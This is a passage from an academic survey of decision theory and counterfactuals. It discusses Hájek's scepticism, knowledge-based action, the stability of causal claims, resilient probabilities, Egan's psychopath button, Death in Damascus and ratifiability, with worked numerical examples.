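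Gallow replies that causal decision theorists already agree that you should not throw. When they call their theory causal, they mean that an agent should consider what difference her choice makes. Your throw causes the window to break, and you might have to pay for the glass, but your choice makes no difference to whether it breaks.

Hedden also argues that Lewis's theory ignores the value of something you enjoy for its own sake, such as a walk before dinner, because the walk does not cause itself. Gallow answers that Lewis's formula uses the value of the option and the hypothesis together, which includes the value of the walk.

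They have one substantive disagreement. Hedden thinks that if there is no fact about which outcome an option would have, there may well be no fact about the chances either. James Joyce had a similar worry. He thinks there is no answer to the question of how likely an additional child, one you never actually have, would be to grow up to be a dentist.

Joyce and Jordan Howard Sobel therefore developed a version of causal decision theory that doesn't require determinate chances. For each way the world might be, the agent spreads her confidence over the ways things might go if she took the option. She then averages these, weighting each by her probability that the world is that way. Joyce adds that the agent's confidence must respect whatever chances there are. For Gallow's coin, she must split her confidence evenly between heads and tails, which again gives −$99.50.

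The original formula needs there to be true predictions about outcomes, Lewis's needs true predictions about chances, and Joyce and Sobel's needs neither. On all three, whatever the theory is called, the agent may act without knowing what would happen.

### Hájek's scepticism

Hájek argues in *Most Counterfactuals are False* that bets like Gallow's are the normal case, not rare exceptions that might let causal decision theorists keep the original formula. If a coin is never tossed, nothing about the world makes it true that it would have landed heads, because if something did, the toss would not have been a matter of chance. The same applies to a heavily biased coin. If tails had even a one in a million chance, the coin might have landed tails, so it is false that it would have landed heads. "If I were to jump, I would come down" is false too, because quantum mechanics leaves a minute chance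 that I wouldn't come down, just as it leaves a minute chance of the air leaving Hájek's office.

The rule that a counterfactual is true whenever the chance is high enough leads to a contradiction. Hájek imagines tossing a coin 100 million times, with a 0.999999 chance of heads on each toss. Under the rule, it is true of each toss that it would land heads, so all 100 million would land heads. But the chance of that is only about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so by the same rule it is also true that they would not all land heads. A higher threshold doesn't help, since a longer series of tosses creates the same problem.

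Hájek thinks people can properly go on saying that they would come down if they jumped. In his view, this is false but close to the truth that they would be overwhelmingly likely to come down. His later paper *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* proposes that a counterfactual is true only if its consequent had a chance of 1, given its antecedent, shortly before the time in question. He also recognises probabilistic counterfactuals, such as "If I had tossed this fair coin, it's 50% probable that it would have landed heads," which is true. So even if Hájek is right, an agent can have true predictions about her options as long as they are about chances, and these are the predictions Lewis's formula uses.

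### Consequentialism

Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, applies this scepticism to the moral theory that the right action is the one with the best consequences. An action that nobody performs has no consequences, so the theory has to be about the consequences each action would have. Hájek thinks there is usually no truth about what those consequences would be.

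His clearest case is a psychopath who is thinking of connecting a doomsday device that will go off if a fair coin lands heads. It is true neither that billions of people would die if he connected it nor that they would all survive. A theory based only on what would happen therefore can't explain what is wrong with connecting the device. A defender of the theory could correctly reply that billions of people would be exposed to a terrible risk, and that this is bad. But as Hájek notes, this reply counts only the badness of being at risk and leaves out the badness of the deaths that might follow. This is the same mistake as valuing Gallow's bet at zero.

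Ordinary choices have the same problem in the long run. In another of Hájek's examples, you help an old lady across the street when you could have gone to the pub. Small changes in timing affect which children people conceive, and so the rest of history. Even if the laws of nature leave nothing to chance, "you go to the pub" covers arriving at many slightly different moments, which lead to very different futures. Specifying the exact moment doesn't help you choose, because you can't decide to arrive 17 milliseconds after a given second instead of 18. Philosophers already worried that we are clueless about the distant effects of what we do. Hájek adds that we are clumsy, since we could not aim at the better future even if someone told us which arrival time would produce it.

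He thinks consequentialists should instead rank actions by the average value of their possible consequences, weighted by probability. Arriving a millisecond later may change who is born, but it hardly changes the chance that a future dictator is born. A probability that stays much the same as we learn more details is called resilient. The comparison between two actions is even more stable. We may have no idea how much good a donation to Oxfam will do over the next thousand years, yet be almost certain that it has better prospects than a killing spree.

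Hájek suggests weighting each consequence either by its chance given the action or by the agent's confidence in it given the action, and for some choices the difference matters. In Sophie's case, the agent's confidence is the evidential decision theorist's 90%. On the same simplified numbers, her chance of dying young is already either 1 or 0, and averaging over the two possibilities gives the causal decision theorist's 18%. A causal decision theorist who agrees with Hájek about counterfactuals should therefore use the average of the chances.

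### Replies to the sceptic

Some philosophers accept that chance is everywhere and still think there are facts about what would have happened. According to H. Orri Stefánsson, among others, these facts are primitive, meaning nothing else about the world determines them. On this view, if you had tossed a coin 1,000 times, there is an exact number of heads you would have got, though no one could find it out. If this is right, the original formula works for Gallow's bet. Exactly one of the two outcomes would result, you should be 50% confident in each, and the bet is worth −$99.50.

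The main attraction of this view is that it treats "would" like "will". Most people accept that "This coin will land heads" can be true before the toss, even though the outcome is a matter of chance. Hájek points out that the toss soon settles whether this prediction was true, whereas nothing settles how an untossed coin would have landed. The view also requires an enormous number of extra facts, at least one for every possible if-clause. Hájek makes this a central objection in *Contra counterfactism* (2021), and adds that the view leads to a worse scepticism about counterfactuals than his own.

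Kocurek, in *Does Chance Undermine Would?*, also compares counterfactuals with claims about the future, but draws a more modest conclusion. A claim is settled when its chance is 1. Most claims about the future are unsettled, but that does not make them false. Kocurek thinks the same goes for counterfactuals, so the argument from chance could show that most of them are unsettled, but not that they are false.

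His best evidence is about how confident people should be. If a fair coin is never flipped, you should be almost certain that it would have landed heads at least once if someone had flipped it a billion times. But you should be certain that the chance of this would have been less than 100%, because a billion tails in a row is possible. If "would" meant "would with a 100% chance", as it does on Hájek's account, then saying the coin would have landed heads at least once would be equivalent to saying there would have been a 100% chance of it, and you should be equally confident in both claims.

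This matters to anyone who wants to use the original formula. Suppose you could pay one cent for a bet that wins you $1 million if at least one of a billion coin flips lands heads. A sceptic who is certain that "I would win" and "I would lose" are both false has to value the bet at zero. On Kocurek's view, you can be almost certain that you would win, so the formula values the bet at almost $1 million. The sceptic can get the same result only by switching to a formula that uses chances. Schwarz doubts that Kocurek has fully answered the sceptic, because Kocurek's theory predicts which inferences sound right but doesn't explain what it takes for a counterfactual to be true.

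Brian Skyrms proposed that a person's confidence in a counterfactual should equal the average of the chances the consequent might have had, given the antecedent, weighted by how likely the person thinks each chance is. By this rule, someone who doesn't enter a fair lottery with 100 tickets should be 1% confident that she would have won if she had bought one. Schultheis, in *Counterfactual Probability*, shows that this plausible rule conflicts with standard probability theory.

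Suppose you know that an untossed coin was fair, so by Skyrms's rule you are 50% confident that it would have landed heads. The rule also implies that if you were certain this counterfactual was true, you would have to be certain that heads had a chance of 1, and if you were certain it was false, that heads did not have a chance of 1. So if you learned whether the counterfactual was true, you would also learn whether the chance was 1, and the two answers would always match. You should therefore have given the two claims the same probability to begin with. But you gave the counterfactual a probability of 50% and the claim that the chance was 1 a probability of 0, since you knew the coin was fair.

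Schultheis proposes that a counterfactual's meaning depends on which information the speaker holds fixed, and so can change when the speaker learns something new. Her version of the rule applies only to the counterfactual as the speaker means it given that information, which blocks the argument. Santorio (2025), in *Probabilities of Counterfactuals Are Counterfactual Probabilities*, replaces Skyrms's conditional chance with the chance of the consequent on the counterfactual supposition that the antecedent is true. An agent can use Lewis's formula without resolving this debate, because the formula requires probabilities for hypotheses about chances but not for counterfactuals such as "the untossed coin would have landed heads".

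*Should We Be Skeptics or Contextualists About Counterfactual Conditionals?* surveys another group of replies, which make the truth of a counterfactual depend on the context. On this view, it is true in most conversations that you would come down if you jumped, because nobody is thinking about quantum mechanics. This may be a good account of ordinary speech, but it makes truth a poor guide to action. When nobody is considering crashes, it might be true that you would arrive safely if you drove home without a seatbelt. You should still wear the seatbelt, because there is a small chance of a crash.

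### Acting only on what one knows

John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley made the best case for demanding more than a probability. In *Knowledge and Action* (2008), they argued that people should treat something as a reason for acting only if they know it. Part of their evidence is the way people criticise each other's decisions. In one example, Hannah and Sarah have a restaurant reservation and are short of time. Hannah follows a hunch that the restaurant is down a street on the left, and she is wrong. Sarah can fairly complain that Hannah shouldn't have gone that way, since she didn't know the restaurant was there.

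Another example, which Hawthorne had used earlier, involves a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a prize of $5,000. Someone offers a ticket holder one cent for her ticket. She reasons that she will get nothing if she keeps it and a cent if she sells it, so she should sell. This is clearly bad reasoning, even though her prediction that she will get nothing if she keeps the ticket has a 99.99% chance of being true. On Hawthorne and Stanley's view, the reasoning is bad because she does not know that she will get nothing.

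Many philosophers, including Ernest Sosa and Timothy Williamson, think that a person knows something only if her belief could not easily have been false. If they are right, Hawthorne and Stanley's principle requires predictions to be robustly true, meaning true across the possibilities that could easily have come about. The ticket holder's prediction fails this test because the draw could easily have gone her way. The walker's prediction, that she will have to carry her umbrella if she takes it, passes.

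But the walker's other prediction is a problem for the principle. She doesn't know that she will get wet if she leaves the umbrella at home, since there is a 40% chance it won't rain. It is still rational for her to take the umbrella because she might get wet. Hawthorne and Stanley reply that people can act on probabilities they know. The walker knows from the forecast that she has a 60% chance of getting wet without the umbrella, and that is her reason for taking it.

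This is a sensible reply, but it weakens the argument from the lottery. The ticket holder knows that she has a one in 10,000 chance of winning $5,000. Her ticket is therefore worth 50 cents on average, and she should not sell it for one cent. Expected utility is enough to explain her mistake, which was to treat a probability of 99.99% as if it were 100%.

A person can also seem right to act on a belief that is not knowledge. Suppose a traveller looks at a station clock that is usually reliable, sees that it is ten to nine, and walks to her platform because she believes that if she walks she will catch the nine o'clock train. The clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago, so she has the right time by luck. She doesn't know that she will catch the train if she walks, but it would be odd to criticise her for not running. Defenders of the principle can answer that she broke the rule but has a good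 excuse. They then need to explain why walking was a mistake at all, when any sensible person with her evidence would have done the same.

Jessica Brown (2008) argued that knowledge is sometimes not enough. In her example, a surgeon sees a patient in the morning and decides to remove the diseased left kidney. That afternoon she checks the notes before she operates. A student wonders whether she has forgotten which kidney it is. A nurse replies that of course she knows, but that she shouldn't operate without checking, given what would happen if she got it wrong. If there were a one in 10,000 chance that she had misremembered, and removing the wrong kidney would be a million times worse than losing a minute, it would be worth taking up to 100 minutes to rule the mistake out. Stanley would say that when so much is at stake, the surgeon may not know which kidney it is. But the risk is large enough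 that she should check, whether or not we say that she knows.

The idea of acting on known probabilities also becomes harder to apply when the agent is unsure what the chances are. The earlier bet costs $100 and pays $300 on heads, so it is worth taking only if heads is more than one-third likely. If the chance of heads is again equally likely to be 30% or 60%, the bet is worth −$10 in the first case and $80 in the second, which averages to $35. If you care only about average winnings, you should take it. But you don't know that you would win or that the true chance is in your favour, and you do know that the chance is not 45%, the probability you are acting on. You may know that your evidence makes heads 45% likely, but that could be true even if the chance is actually 30% and you would do better not to bet.

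## Must the prediction hold in other circumstances?

A guest is choosing how to get to a wedding. If he took the train, he would arrive on time. But if he took the train and got off at the junction to buy a coffee, he would miss his connection and arrive late. Both predictions can be true, even though taking the train and stopping for coffee is one way of taking the train.

Philosophers call such pairs Sobel sequences, after J. Howard Sobel, who pointed them out to David Lewis. They show that adding a detail to the if-clause of a true counterfactual can make it false. On the closest-worlds account, this happens because the extra detail can change which worlds are closest. In the closest worlds where the guest takes the train, he stays in his seat. The worlds where he gets off for coffee are less like ours, and in those he is late.

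Haze's *Sufficient Conditions for Counterfactual Transitivity and Antecedent Strengthening* shows that adding a detail to the antecedent of a true conditional cannot make it false if all the worlds relevant to the longer conditional were already relevant to the shorter one. If the guest could easily have been tempted by the coffee, some worlds where he gets off would be relevant to the original prediction too, so it would be false that he would arrive on time if he took the train.

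Schwarz's *Reversible Sobel Sequences* discusses Lewis's own example. It might be true that if the US had destroyed its nuclear weapons in 1965, there would have been war, and also true that if every country had destroyed its nuclear weapons, there would have been peace. But someone who thinks about universal disarmament first will find the claim about the US doubtful. Philosophers disagree about why the order matters. An official deciding in 1965 whether the US should disarm would not have needed to know why. Thinking about universal disarmament doesn't make it any more likely, so she could just have asked how likely other countries were to follow.

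### Different ways of doing the same thing

The guest can decide whether to get off for coffee, so he should treat the two ways of taking the train as separate options. Agents often have less control than this. Hájek's pub-goer, for example, can't choose the exact moment he arrives.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright distinguishes counterfactuals that hold for one way of implementing an action from those that hold for every way. A government considering a policy usually needs only the first kind, because it will implement the policy in some particular way.

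*Stability, Breadth and Guidance* (Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, 2018) illustrates the difference with an example about cholesterol. High levels of low-density cholesterol are a major cause of heart disease, while high-density cholesterol is mostly harmless. Suppose a diet would reduce a patient's cholesterol by 30 points, all of it low-density. She can rely on the prediction that if she lowered her cholesterol with this diet, her risk of heart disease would fall, even though losing 30 points of high-density cholesterol would not have helped her.

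She would make a mistake if she compared diets by total cholesterol alone. Another diet might remove 40 points, only 10 of them low-density, and so look better than the first diet while removing a third as much of the harmful kind. To compare the diets by total cholesterol, she would need "if I lowered my cholesterol, my risk would fall" to hold for both, and to the same degree per point.

### Sensitive and insensitive causes

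Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and breaks it. If she had thrown it slightly earlier, or in a light wind, the bottle would still have broken. Now suppose Billy has promised to throw a rock at the bottle if and only if Suzy scratches her nose. She does, Billy throws, and the bottle breaks. It was true that if she scratched her nose the bottle would break, but only because Billy was there and had made his promise.

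*Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (Woodward 2006) calls a causal claim sensitive if it is true in the actual circumstances but would fail in somewhat different ones. The claim about Suzy's nose is sensitive, and the claim about her rock is fairly insensitive.

Woodward distinguishes insensitivity from invariance under interventions, which he thinks a relationship needs in order to be causal. A relationship is invariant if it continues to hold when something from outside changes the supposed cause. A falling barometer is a sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring one on, so the relationship isn't invariant. The relationship between Suzy scratching her nose and the bottle breaking is invariant, because getting her to scratch her nose would break the bottle. Insensitivity is about changes in things other than the cause and the effect.

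Causal decision theorists would say that an agent needs invariance under the intervention she is considering, but not insensitivity. If Suzy wants the bottle broken and has just heard Billy's promise, scratching her nose is a good way to get it broken. She might want to check that Billy is still there, but once she has, it doesn't matter that her plan would have failed without him.

Woodward says that when people judge how sensitive a causal claim is, they mostly consider circumstances that are not too far-fetched. If a driver skids on ice at 60 mph, people care more about what would have happened at 55 mph than at 30. They also care more about removing something that was there, such as Billy's promise, than about adding something new, such as a steel barrier in front of the bottle. Economists worry if a generalization would fail when prices change, but not if it would fail when surgeons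 alter people's brains.

These are good descriptions of how people judge causes, but someone making a decision should ask how likely each circumstance is. If Suzy has heard that someone is about to put up a steel barrier, she should take it into account, however strange it would seem to a bystander. Woodward himself says that a being who knew all the laws of nature and every fact about the world would have little use for the idea of sensitivity. Such a being could work out what would happen in the actual circumstances. We have to consider several sets of circumstances because we don't know which one we are in.

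Woodward also argues that people judge a causal claim mainly by what would happen if the cause occurred, and less by what would happen if it didn't. Lewis imagined writing a letter of recommendation that gets someone a job, which changes where other people work, whom they marry and which children they have. One of those children eventually dies. "If Lewis wrote the letter, this person would die" is very sensitive, because many small changes would have prevented the person from being born. "If Lewis did not write it, this person would not die" is much less sensitive, because without the letter the person would almost certainly never have existed. The claim that the letter caused the death sounds odd, and Woodward thinks this is because the first conditional is so sensitive. But someone deciding whether to write the letter would need both conditionals, since each describes one of his options.

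### Resilient probabilities and stable beliefs

The idea of a resilient probability, which Hájek used in comparing actions, comes from Brian Skyrms's *Resiliency, propensities, and causal necessity* (1977). To make it exact, suppose A is an option, C is an outcome, and we have chosen a class of further facts. The probability of C given A is resilient to within some amount ε over that class if, for every fact F in it,

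|P(C | A and F) − P(C | A)| ≤ ε

It matters which facts the class includes. If it includes the fact that C happens, no probability of C between 0 and 1 is perfectly resilient, since anyone who learns that C happens should raise that probability to 1.

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *credal resilience* compares two coins. You have flipped coin A thousands of times and found that it is fair. Coin B may be biased, but you have no idea in which direction. You should be 50% confident that each coin will land heads on its next flip. If each then landed heads four times in a row, you should stay close to 50% for coin A but become much more confident that coin B will land heads again (83% confident, if you began by treating every degree of bias as equally likely). Before those four flips, though, a single bet on heads is worth the same with either coin.

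On Hannes Leitgeb's account, a rational agent believes a proposition outright if and only if she gives it a stably high probability. Roughly, this means that its probability would stay above some threshold of at least one half, whatever she learned that was compatible with her beliefs.

The lottery ticket holder from the last section is 99.99% sure that her ticket will lose. But if she learned that either her ticket or ticket number 7 had won, her confidence should fall to 50%. So if she considers each ticket separately, her confidence isn't stably high, and on Leitgeb's account she shouldn't believe that her ticket will lose.

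Staffel (2015), in *Beliefs, buses and lotteries*, argues that rational belief can't be stably high probability, though she explains why the theory that it is attracts people. The theory combines three things that had seemed incompatible: beliefs can be logically consistent, degrees of belief can obey the laws of probability, and people can believe whatever they are confident enough of.

Belief is a poor test of which predictions to act on, whichever account of belief is right. The ticket holder can value her ticket correctly using a probability that isn't stable, and Brown's surgeon should check the notes even if her confidence would stay above 90% whatever she learned.

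### Two treatments

A doctor can give a patient either of two treatments with the same cost and side effects. Treatment X has an 80% chance of working in each patient. Treatment Y always works in 80% of patients and never works in the other 20%, and the doctor can't tell which group a patient belongs to.

If success is worth 1 and failure 0, both treatments have an expected utility of 0.8. The prediction about X is perfectly resilient over facts about which group the patient is in, while the prediction about Y would change to 1 or 0. But since the doctor has no way of finding out, she has no reason to prefer X. Things change if she can learn more, treats different patients or gets a second try:

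| Situation | Chance that X works | Chance that Y works |
|---|---|---|
| One patient, group unknown | 80% | 80% |
| The patient is known to respond to Y | 80% | 100% |
| The patient is known not to respond to Y | 80% | 0% |
| A clinic where half of patients respond to Y | 80% | 50% |
| Two attempts with the same treatment | 96% | 80% |

Suppose a test shows whether Y will work in a given patient. The doctor can then give Y to the 80% of patients who respond to it and X to everyone else. Before she tests a patient, her chance of success is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, up from 0.8 without the test. If success is worth $10,000 to the patient, the test is worth up to $1,600. The test helps only because Y is unstable. If Y had an 80% chance of working in every patient, as X does, the test could not raise her chance of success above 80%.

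Leonard Savage and I. J. Good proved a general result that Frank Ramsey had sketched earlier. *The Double Life of Probability* (Dziurosz-Serafinowicz, 2017) describes it as showing that an informed decision always has at least as much expected utility as an uninformed one. The basic reason is that an agent who gets free information can still do whatever she would have done without it.

Information is usually worth more when probabilities are less resilient, but not always. If the doctor's only alternative to Y were to do nothing, and Y were free and harmless, she should give Y to everyone. The test would be worthless, even though it would move the probability of success to 0 or 1.

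A change in the mix of patients also makes one treatment better than the other. If the doctor moves to a clinic where only half of patients respond to Y, she should use X. If she doesn't notice the difference and keeps using Y, she will cure about 30 fewer patients in every hundred than she would with X. But uncertainty about the mix isn't by itself a reason to prefer X. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that 65% and that 95% of the clinic's patients respond to Y. The average is still 80%, so for her next patient the treatments are equally good.

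X would be better than Y if she had to cure at least 70 of the clinic's 100 patients, perhaps to stop an outbreak. X would almost certainly be enough, because it would cure 80, give or take a few. Y would cure either 65 or 95, so it would have only a 50% chance of being enough.

The last row of the table assumes that a second attempt with X is as likely to work as the first. After a failure, it is worth trying X again but pointless to try Y again. A doctor who can switch treatments has a 96% chance of success whichever she tries first, as long as she uses X second.

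### Which circumstances matter

Call the circumstances that an agent thinks possible F₁, F₂ and so on, and suppose that her choice neither affects them nor is evidence about them. The probability that her option will lead to C is then a weighted average:

P(C | A) = Σ P(Fᵢ) × P(C | A and Fᵢ)

For treatment Y this average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and for X it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.8. Expected utility depends only on the average, so how much the probability varies between circumstances makes no difference to a single choice. Circumstances that the agent has ruled out get no weight, so what would happen in them doesn't matter either. If Y stopped working at high altitude, that would be irrelevant to a patient staying at sea level.

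It is useful for a prediction to be stable across facts that the agent can't take into account. If a doctor uses the same figure in several clinics without checking who their patients are, she needs it to hold in all of them. If she can't control exactly how a nurse gives the treatment, she needs either a prediction that holds for each way he might do it or a good average over them. But when she can learn a relevant fact in time to use it, she may be better off with a treatment whose success depends on that fact, as she is with Y and the test.

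She can also deal with an unstable prediction by making it more specific. Blanchard and colleagues describe two ways to improve an unstable causal claim. One is to replace it with a broader claim, which holds in more circumstances. Suppose a gene leads people to go bungee-jumping, but only where they can afford it and there is somewhere to jump. Then "this gene causes risk-taking" is broader than "this gene causes bungee-jumping". The other is to replace it with a claim that offers more guidance by stating the conditions it depends on. "High low-density cholesterol causes heart disease" covers the same cases as "high cholesterol causes heart disease", but a doctor can use it to work out which patients to worry about.

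In another example from Blanchard and colleagues, a treatment usually cures people with variant A of a gene. It cures some people with variant B and makes others worse, and there is no manageable way to describe which people it will help. They say a doctor might prefer "the treatment causes recovery" if she wants to help as many people as possible, and "among patients with variant A, the treatment causes recovery" if she wants to avoid harm.

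If she can estimate the probabilities, she can do better than choose between these two sentences. Suppose 70% of patients with variant B recover when treated and 30% get worse, and count leaving them untreated as 0. If getting worse is as bad as recovering is good, the treatment is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, so she should give it. If getting worse is three times as bad, the treatment is worth 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so she should not.

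The agent could change some circumstances. *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* gives the example of Samantha, who lives in a society so racist that people with dark skin get no education and never learn to read. There, genes for dark skin lead to illiteracy, but only because of how other people behave. The instability of this relationship may not matter to someone who only wants to predict who will be able to read. But it matters a great deal to someone who could open the schools to everyone, because she needs to know what would happen if she did.

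The economist Jacob Marschak similarly advised learning only as much about how the economy works as a policy decision requires. A decision may still require a lot of knowledge, especially if the policy itself changes how people behave, as in the Lucas critique.

### Do people prefer stable causes?

People seem to prefer stable causal claims even when the average effect is the same. *Stable Causal Relationships Are Better Causal Relationships* (Vasilyeva, Blanchard and Lombrozo, 2018) reports three experiments with American participants recruited online.

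In the first, 182 people imagined that they were scientists on another planet. One of their questions was whether eating yona plants gives lizard-like animals called zelmos sore antennas. In the initial data, sore antennas were about 40 percentage points more common in zelmos that ate yonas. Participants then saw separate results for zelmos that drank salty water and those that drank fresh water. In the stable version, the difference was about 40 points in both groups. In the unstable version, it was more than 80 points with salty water and close to zero with fresh water.

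Participants agreed less with claims such as "eating yonas causes sore antennas" in the unstable version. They also rated the counterfactual that zelmos that had eaten yonas and drunk salty water would still have developed sore antennas without the water. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement was 5.48 in the stable version and 3.41 in the unstable one, so participants had understood that the water mattered.

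Participants might just have disliked claims that were true of only half the animals. The second experiment, with 393 people, tested this by varying the share of zelmos that drank salty water from 30% to 70%, while keeping the average effect the same. People still preferred the stable claims, and the share of zelmos that drank salty water made no reliable difference to their ratings.

In the third experiment, which was about action, the researchers told 201 people about an imaginary study in which taking folate, a B vitamin, for a year doubled average bone density compared with a placebo. Half of the population had variant A of a certain gene and half had variant B. Some participants read that folate worked equally well for both groups, and others that it worked only for people with variant A. None of them knew which variant they had. Those who read that folate worked for everyone said they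 were 0.42 standard deviations more likely to consider taking it. But they were not significantly more interested in a free brochure about folate, or more willing to spend an hour on a clinical trial.

Vasilyeva and colleagues say that the expected utility of taking folate was the same in both versions, which would make this preference hard to justify. But only the average increase in bone density was the same. If folate doubled the overall average and did nothing for half of people, it must have tripled bone density in the other half. Someone might reasonably value a 50% chance of tripling her bone density less than a certainty of doubling it. Participants would also have had to work out the tripling, because they were told only that density was "much higher" in people with variant A. A treatment that either works or doesn't, like X and Y, would have been a better test.

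The researchers compare their result with Ellsberg's paradox, in which people prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls rather than one with an unknown mixture. They think the resemblance may be superficial, because their participants knew that each variant was equally common. An agent who ranks options by their worst possible outcome would also choose stable folate, since unstable folate might do nothing for her.

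In *It Depends*, Vasilyeva, Murphy and colleagues later studied how 141 children aged four to seven explained events and chose interventions when causes were stable or unstable. The children's reliance on stability changed with age in several of the tasks.

Generally preferring stable causes could still be a sensible habit, because people often reuse what they learn in circumstances that are different and unknown. Vasilyeva and colleagues point out that an unstable relationship leads to larger errors when everyone in a new group shares an unknown background. Suppose a doctor predicts that she will cure 80 of her next 100 patients, who all come from one isolated village where either everyone responds to Y or nobody does. With X she will probably be wrong by only a few patients, but with Y she will be wrong by either 20 or 80.

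## Must the prediction survive the agent's own decision?

Paul is wondering whether to press a button that would kill every psychopath in the world. He thinks the world would be much better without them, but he would rather live among psychopaths than die. He is fairly sure he isn't one, but he also thinks that almost no one except a psychopath would press the button.

Andy Egan published this case in 2007 as a counterexample to causal decision theory. Suppose that a world without psychopaths is worth 10 to Paul, dying is worth −100, and leaving the button alone is worth 0. He is almost certain that he won't press it, and he thinks he has a 5% chance of being a psychopath. Pressing is then worth

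0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5

so causal decision theorists apparently have to tell him to press. But if he learned that he was going to press, he would become 95% confident that he is a psychopath, and pressing would be worth

0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (−100) = −94.5

Paul either was or wasn't a psychopath before he began to deliberate, and pressing the button wouldn't change that. His decision therefore can't affect whether he would survive pressing it, only how likely he should think he is to survive. The doctor in the last section could average over types of patient because she learned nothing about her patient's type by choosing a treatment, whereas Paul learns a great deal about himself from his choice.

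Egan thinks it is clearly irrational to press. Evidential decision theorists agree, because they use the figure of −94.5 from the start. Causal decision theorists can't simply switch to telling Paul not to press, because, as Schwarz points out, if Paul decides against pressing, he should stay confident that he isn't a psychopath, and then pressing looks better again.

### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper described a more symmetrical case in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there. Death explains that he was surprised in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Gibbard and Harper add that Death fills in his appointment book weeks ahead, using very reliable predictions. The man will die if he is in the city named in the book, and otherwise he will live.

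Suppose the book is right 90% of the time, whichever city he ends up in, and he is 20% confident he will go to Aleppo. He should then think there is a 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% chance that the book says Aleppo. That gives him a 74% chance of surviving if he goes there and a 26% chance if he stays, so he should go. But once he is sure he is going, he should think it 90% likely that the book says Aleppo, which makes Damascus look safer, and once he is sure he is staying, Aleppo looks safer.

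If rational people could act only on predictions that survive their decisions, this man could not rationally do anything. Doing nothing wouldn't avoid the problem, since it would mean staying in Damascus. His predictions also fail Dohrn's test for useful conditionals, because each is acceptable only as long as he doesn't rely on it.

### Ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1983 that people should choose options that are ratifiable, which means that they would still look at least as good as the alternatives after the agent had decided on them. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives a causal version of the definition. An option A is ratifiable if, for every alternative B,

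U(A ‖ A) ≥ U(B ‖ A)

Here U(B ‖ A) is the utility that the agent expects to assign to B once she has irrevocably decided on A.

Newcomb's problem is a useful comparison. In it, refusing $1,000 is a sign that you already have $1 million. Gallow's *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* uses a version in which the predictor is right 80% of the time.

| What the agent has decided | Value of taking the money or pressing | Value of refusing or not pressing |
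|---|---|---|
| Take the $1,000 | $201,000 | $200,000 |
| Refuse the $1,000 | $801,000 | $800,000 |
| Press the button | −94.5 | 0 |
| Leave the button alone | 4.5 | 0 |

Deciding to take the $1,000 instead of refusing it lowers your estimate of each option's payoff by $600,000. But taking the money still looks $1,000 better than refusing, so it is ratifiable. The decision changes the predictions but not the ranking of the options, and a causal decision theorist needs only the ranking. In Paul's case, deciding on either option makes the other look better, so neither is ratifiable.

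Joyce distinguishes two rules that someone might base on this idea. On the strong rule, you can't rationally choose an option if you know you will regret choosing it. This rules out every option Paul has. On the weak rule, you can't rationally choose such an option if there is another that you wouldn't regret.

Gallow has an example in which the weak rule works well. Door P always has $100 behind it, and door X always costs you $100. Door Q has $101 behind it if an infallible predictor expected you to choose X, and nothing otherwise. Suppose you are 99.5% confident that you will choose X. Q is then worth 0.995 × $101, or about $100.50, which is slightly more than P. But if you choose Q, you will find nothing, because the predictor will have foreseen your choice. P is the only ratifiable option, and there seems to be no good reason to choose Q.

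A ratifiable option can still be a poor one. Suppose a host who predicts perfectly puts $10 in box A if he expects you to take A, or $100 in box B if he expects you to take B, and leaves the other box empty. Once you have decided on A, you should be sure that A contains $10 and B contains nothing, so A still looks like the better choice. But people who decide on B get $100. Gallow calls decisions like this self-reinforcing, and decisions like the one in Damascus self-frustrating.

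### Deliberating until the estimates settle

Brian Skyrms proposed treating deliberation as a gradual process. The agent starts with an estimate of how likely she is to take each option. She works out what each option is worth, and raises her estimate for those worth more than the average, weighted by her current estimates. The new estimates give her evidence about her circumstances, so she revalues the options and repeats the process until her estimates stop changing.

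Joyce mentions one rule for the size of the steps, which is to multiply the agent's confidence in each option by the option's value divided by the average value. If the man in Damascus counts surviving as 1 and dying as 0, his deliberation goes like this:

| Step | Confidence that he will go to Aleppo | Chance he would survive in Aleppo | Chance he would survive in Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 74% | 26% |
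| 1 | 42% | 57% | 43% |
| 2 | 48% | 51% | 49% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

He ends in equilibrium, with no reason to prefer either city. If he adjusted his confidence in larger steps, becoming 90% confident each time that he would go to whichever city looked better, he would keep changing his mind forever.

Joyce thinks that an agent's current beliefs always determine how she should value her options, but not always what she should do. She should act on her valuations only if they take account of all the relevant evidence she can easily get, and if they are compatible with her being confident that she will do what is best. Paul's initial figure of 4.5 fails both conditions. He hasn't yet taken into account that he now prefers to press, and pressing looks good only because he thinks he is unlikely to do it.

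If Paul keeps deliberating, he will settle when he thinks he has a 1 in 11 chance of being a psychopath, because pressing is then worth 10/11 × 10 − 1/11 × 100 = 0. If he would still think he had a 5% chance of being a psychopath after deciding not to press, he reaches that point when he is about 4.5% confident that he will press. On Joyce's view, he may then either press or not. Many people will find this almost as hard to accept as the original advice, since it still permits him to press.

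The equilibrium can also depend on what the agent assumes about herself. In Joyce's version of another of Egan's cases, you are deciding whether to shoot a king. Killing him is worth 10, missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. There is a 30% chance that you have a brain lesion that would make you miss. Of people with the lesion, 70% have the nerve to shoot, compared with 10% of people without it. Shooting initially has an expected value of 4, but 75% of those who shoot have the lesion, compared with 12.5% of those who don't.

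You reach equilibrium when you are 50% confident that you have the lesion. Your confidence that you will shoot is then 60% if you hold fixed what shooting would tell you about the lesion, or 40% if you hold fixed how the lesion affects people's behaviour. Joyce leans towards the second approach but says he has no principled argument against the first.

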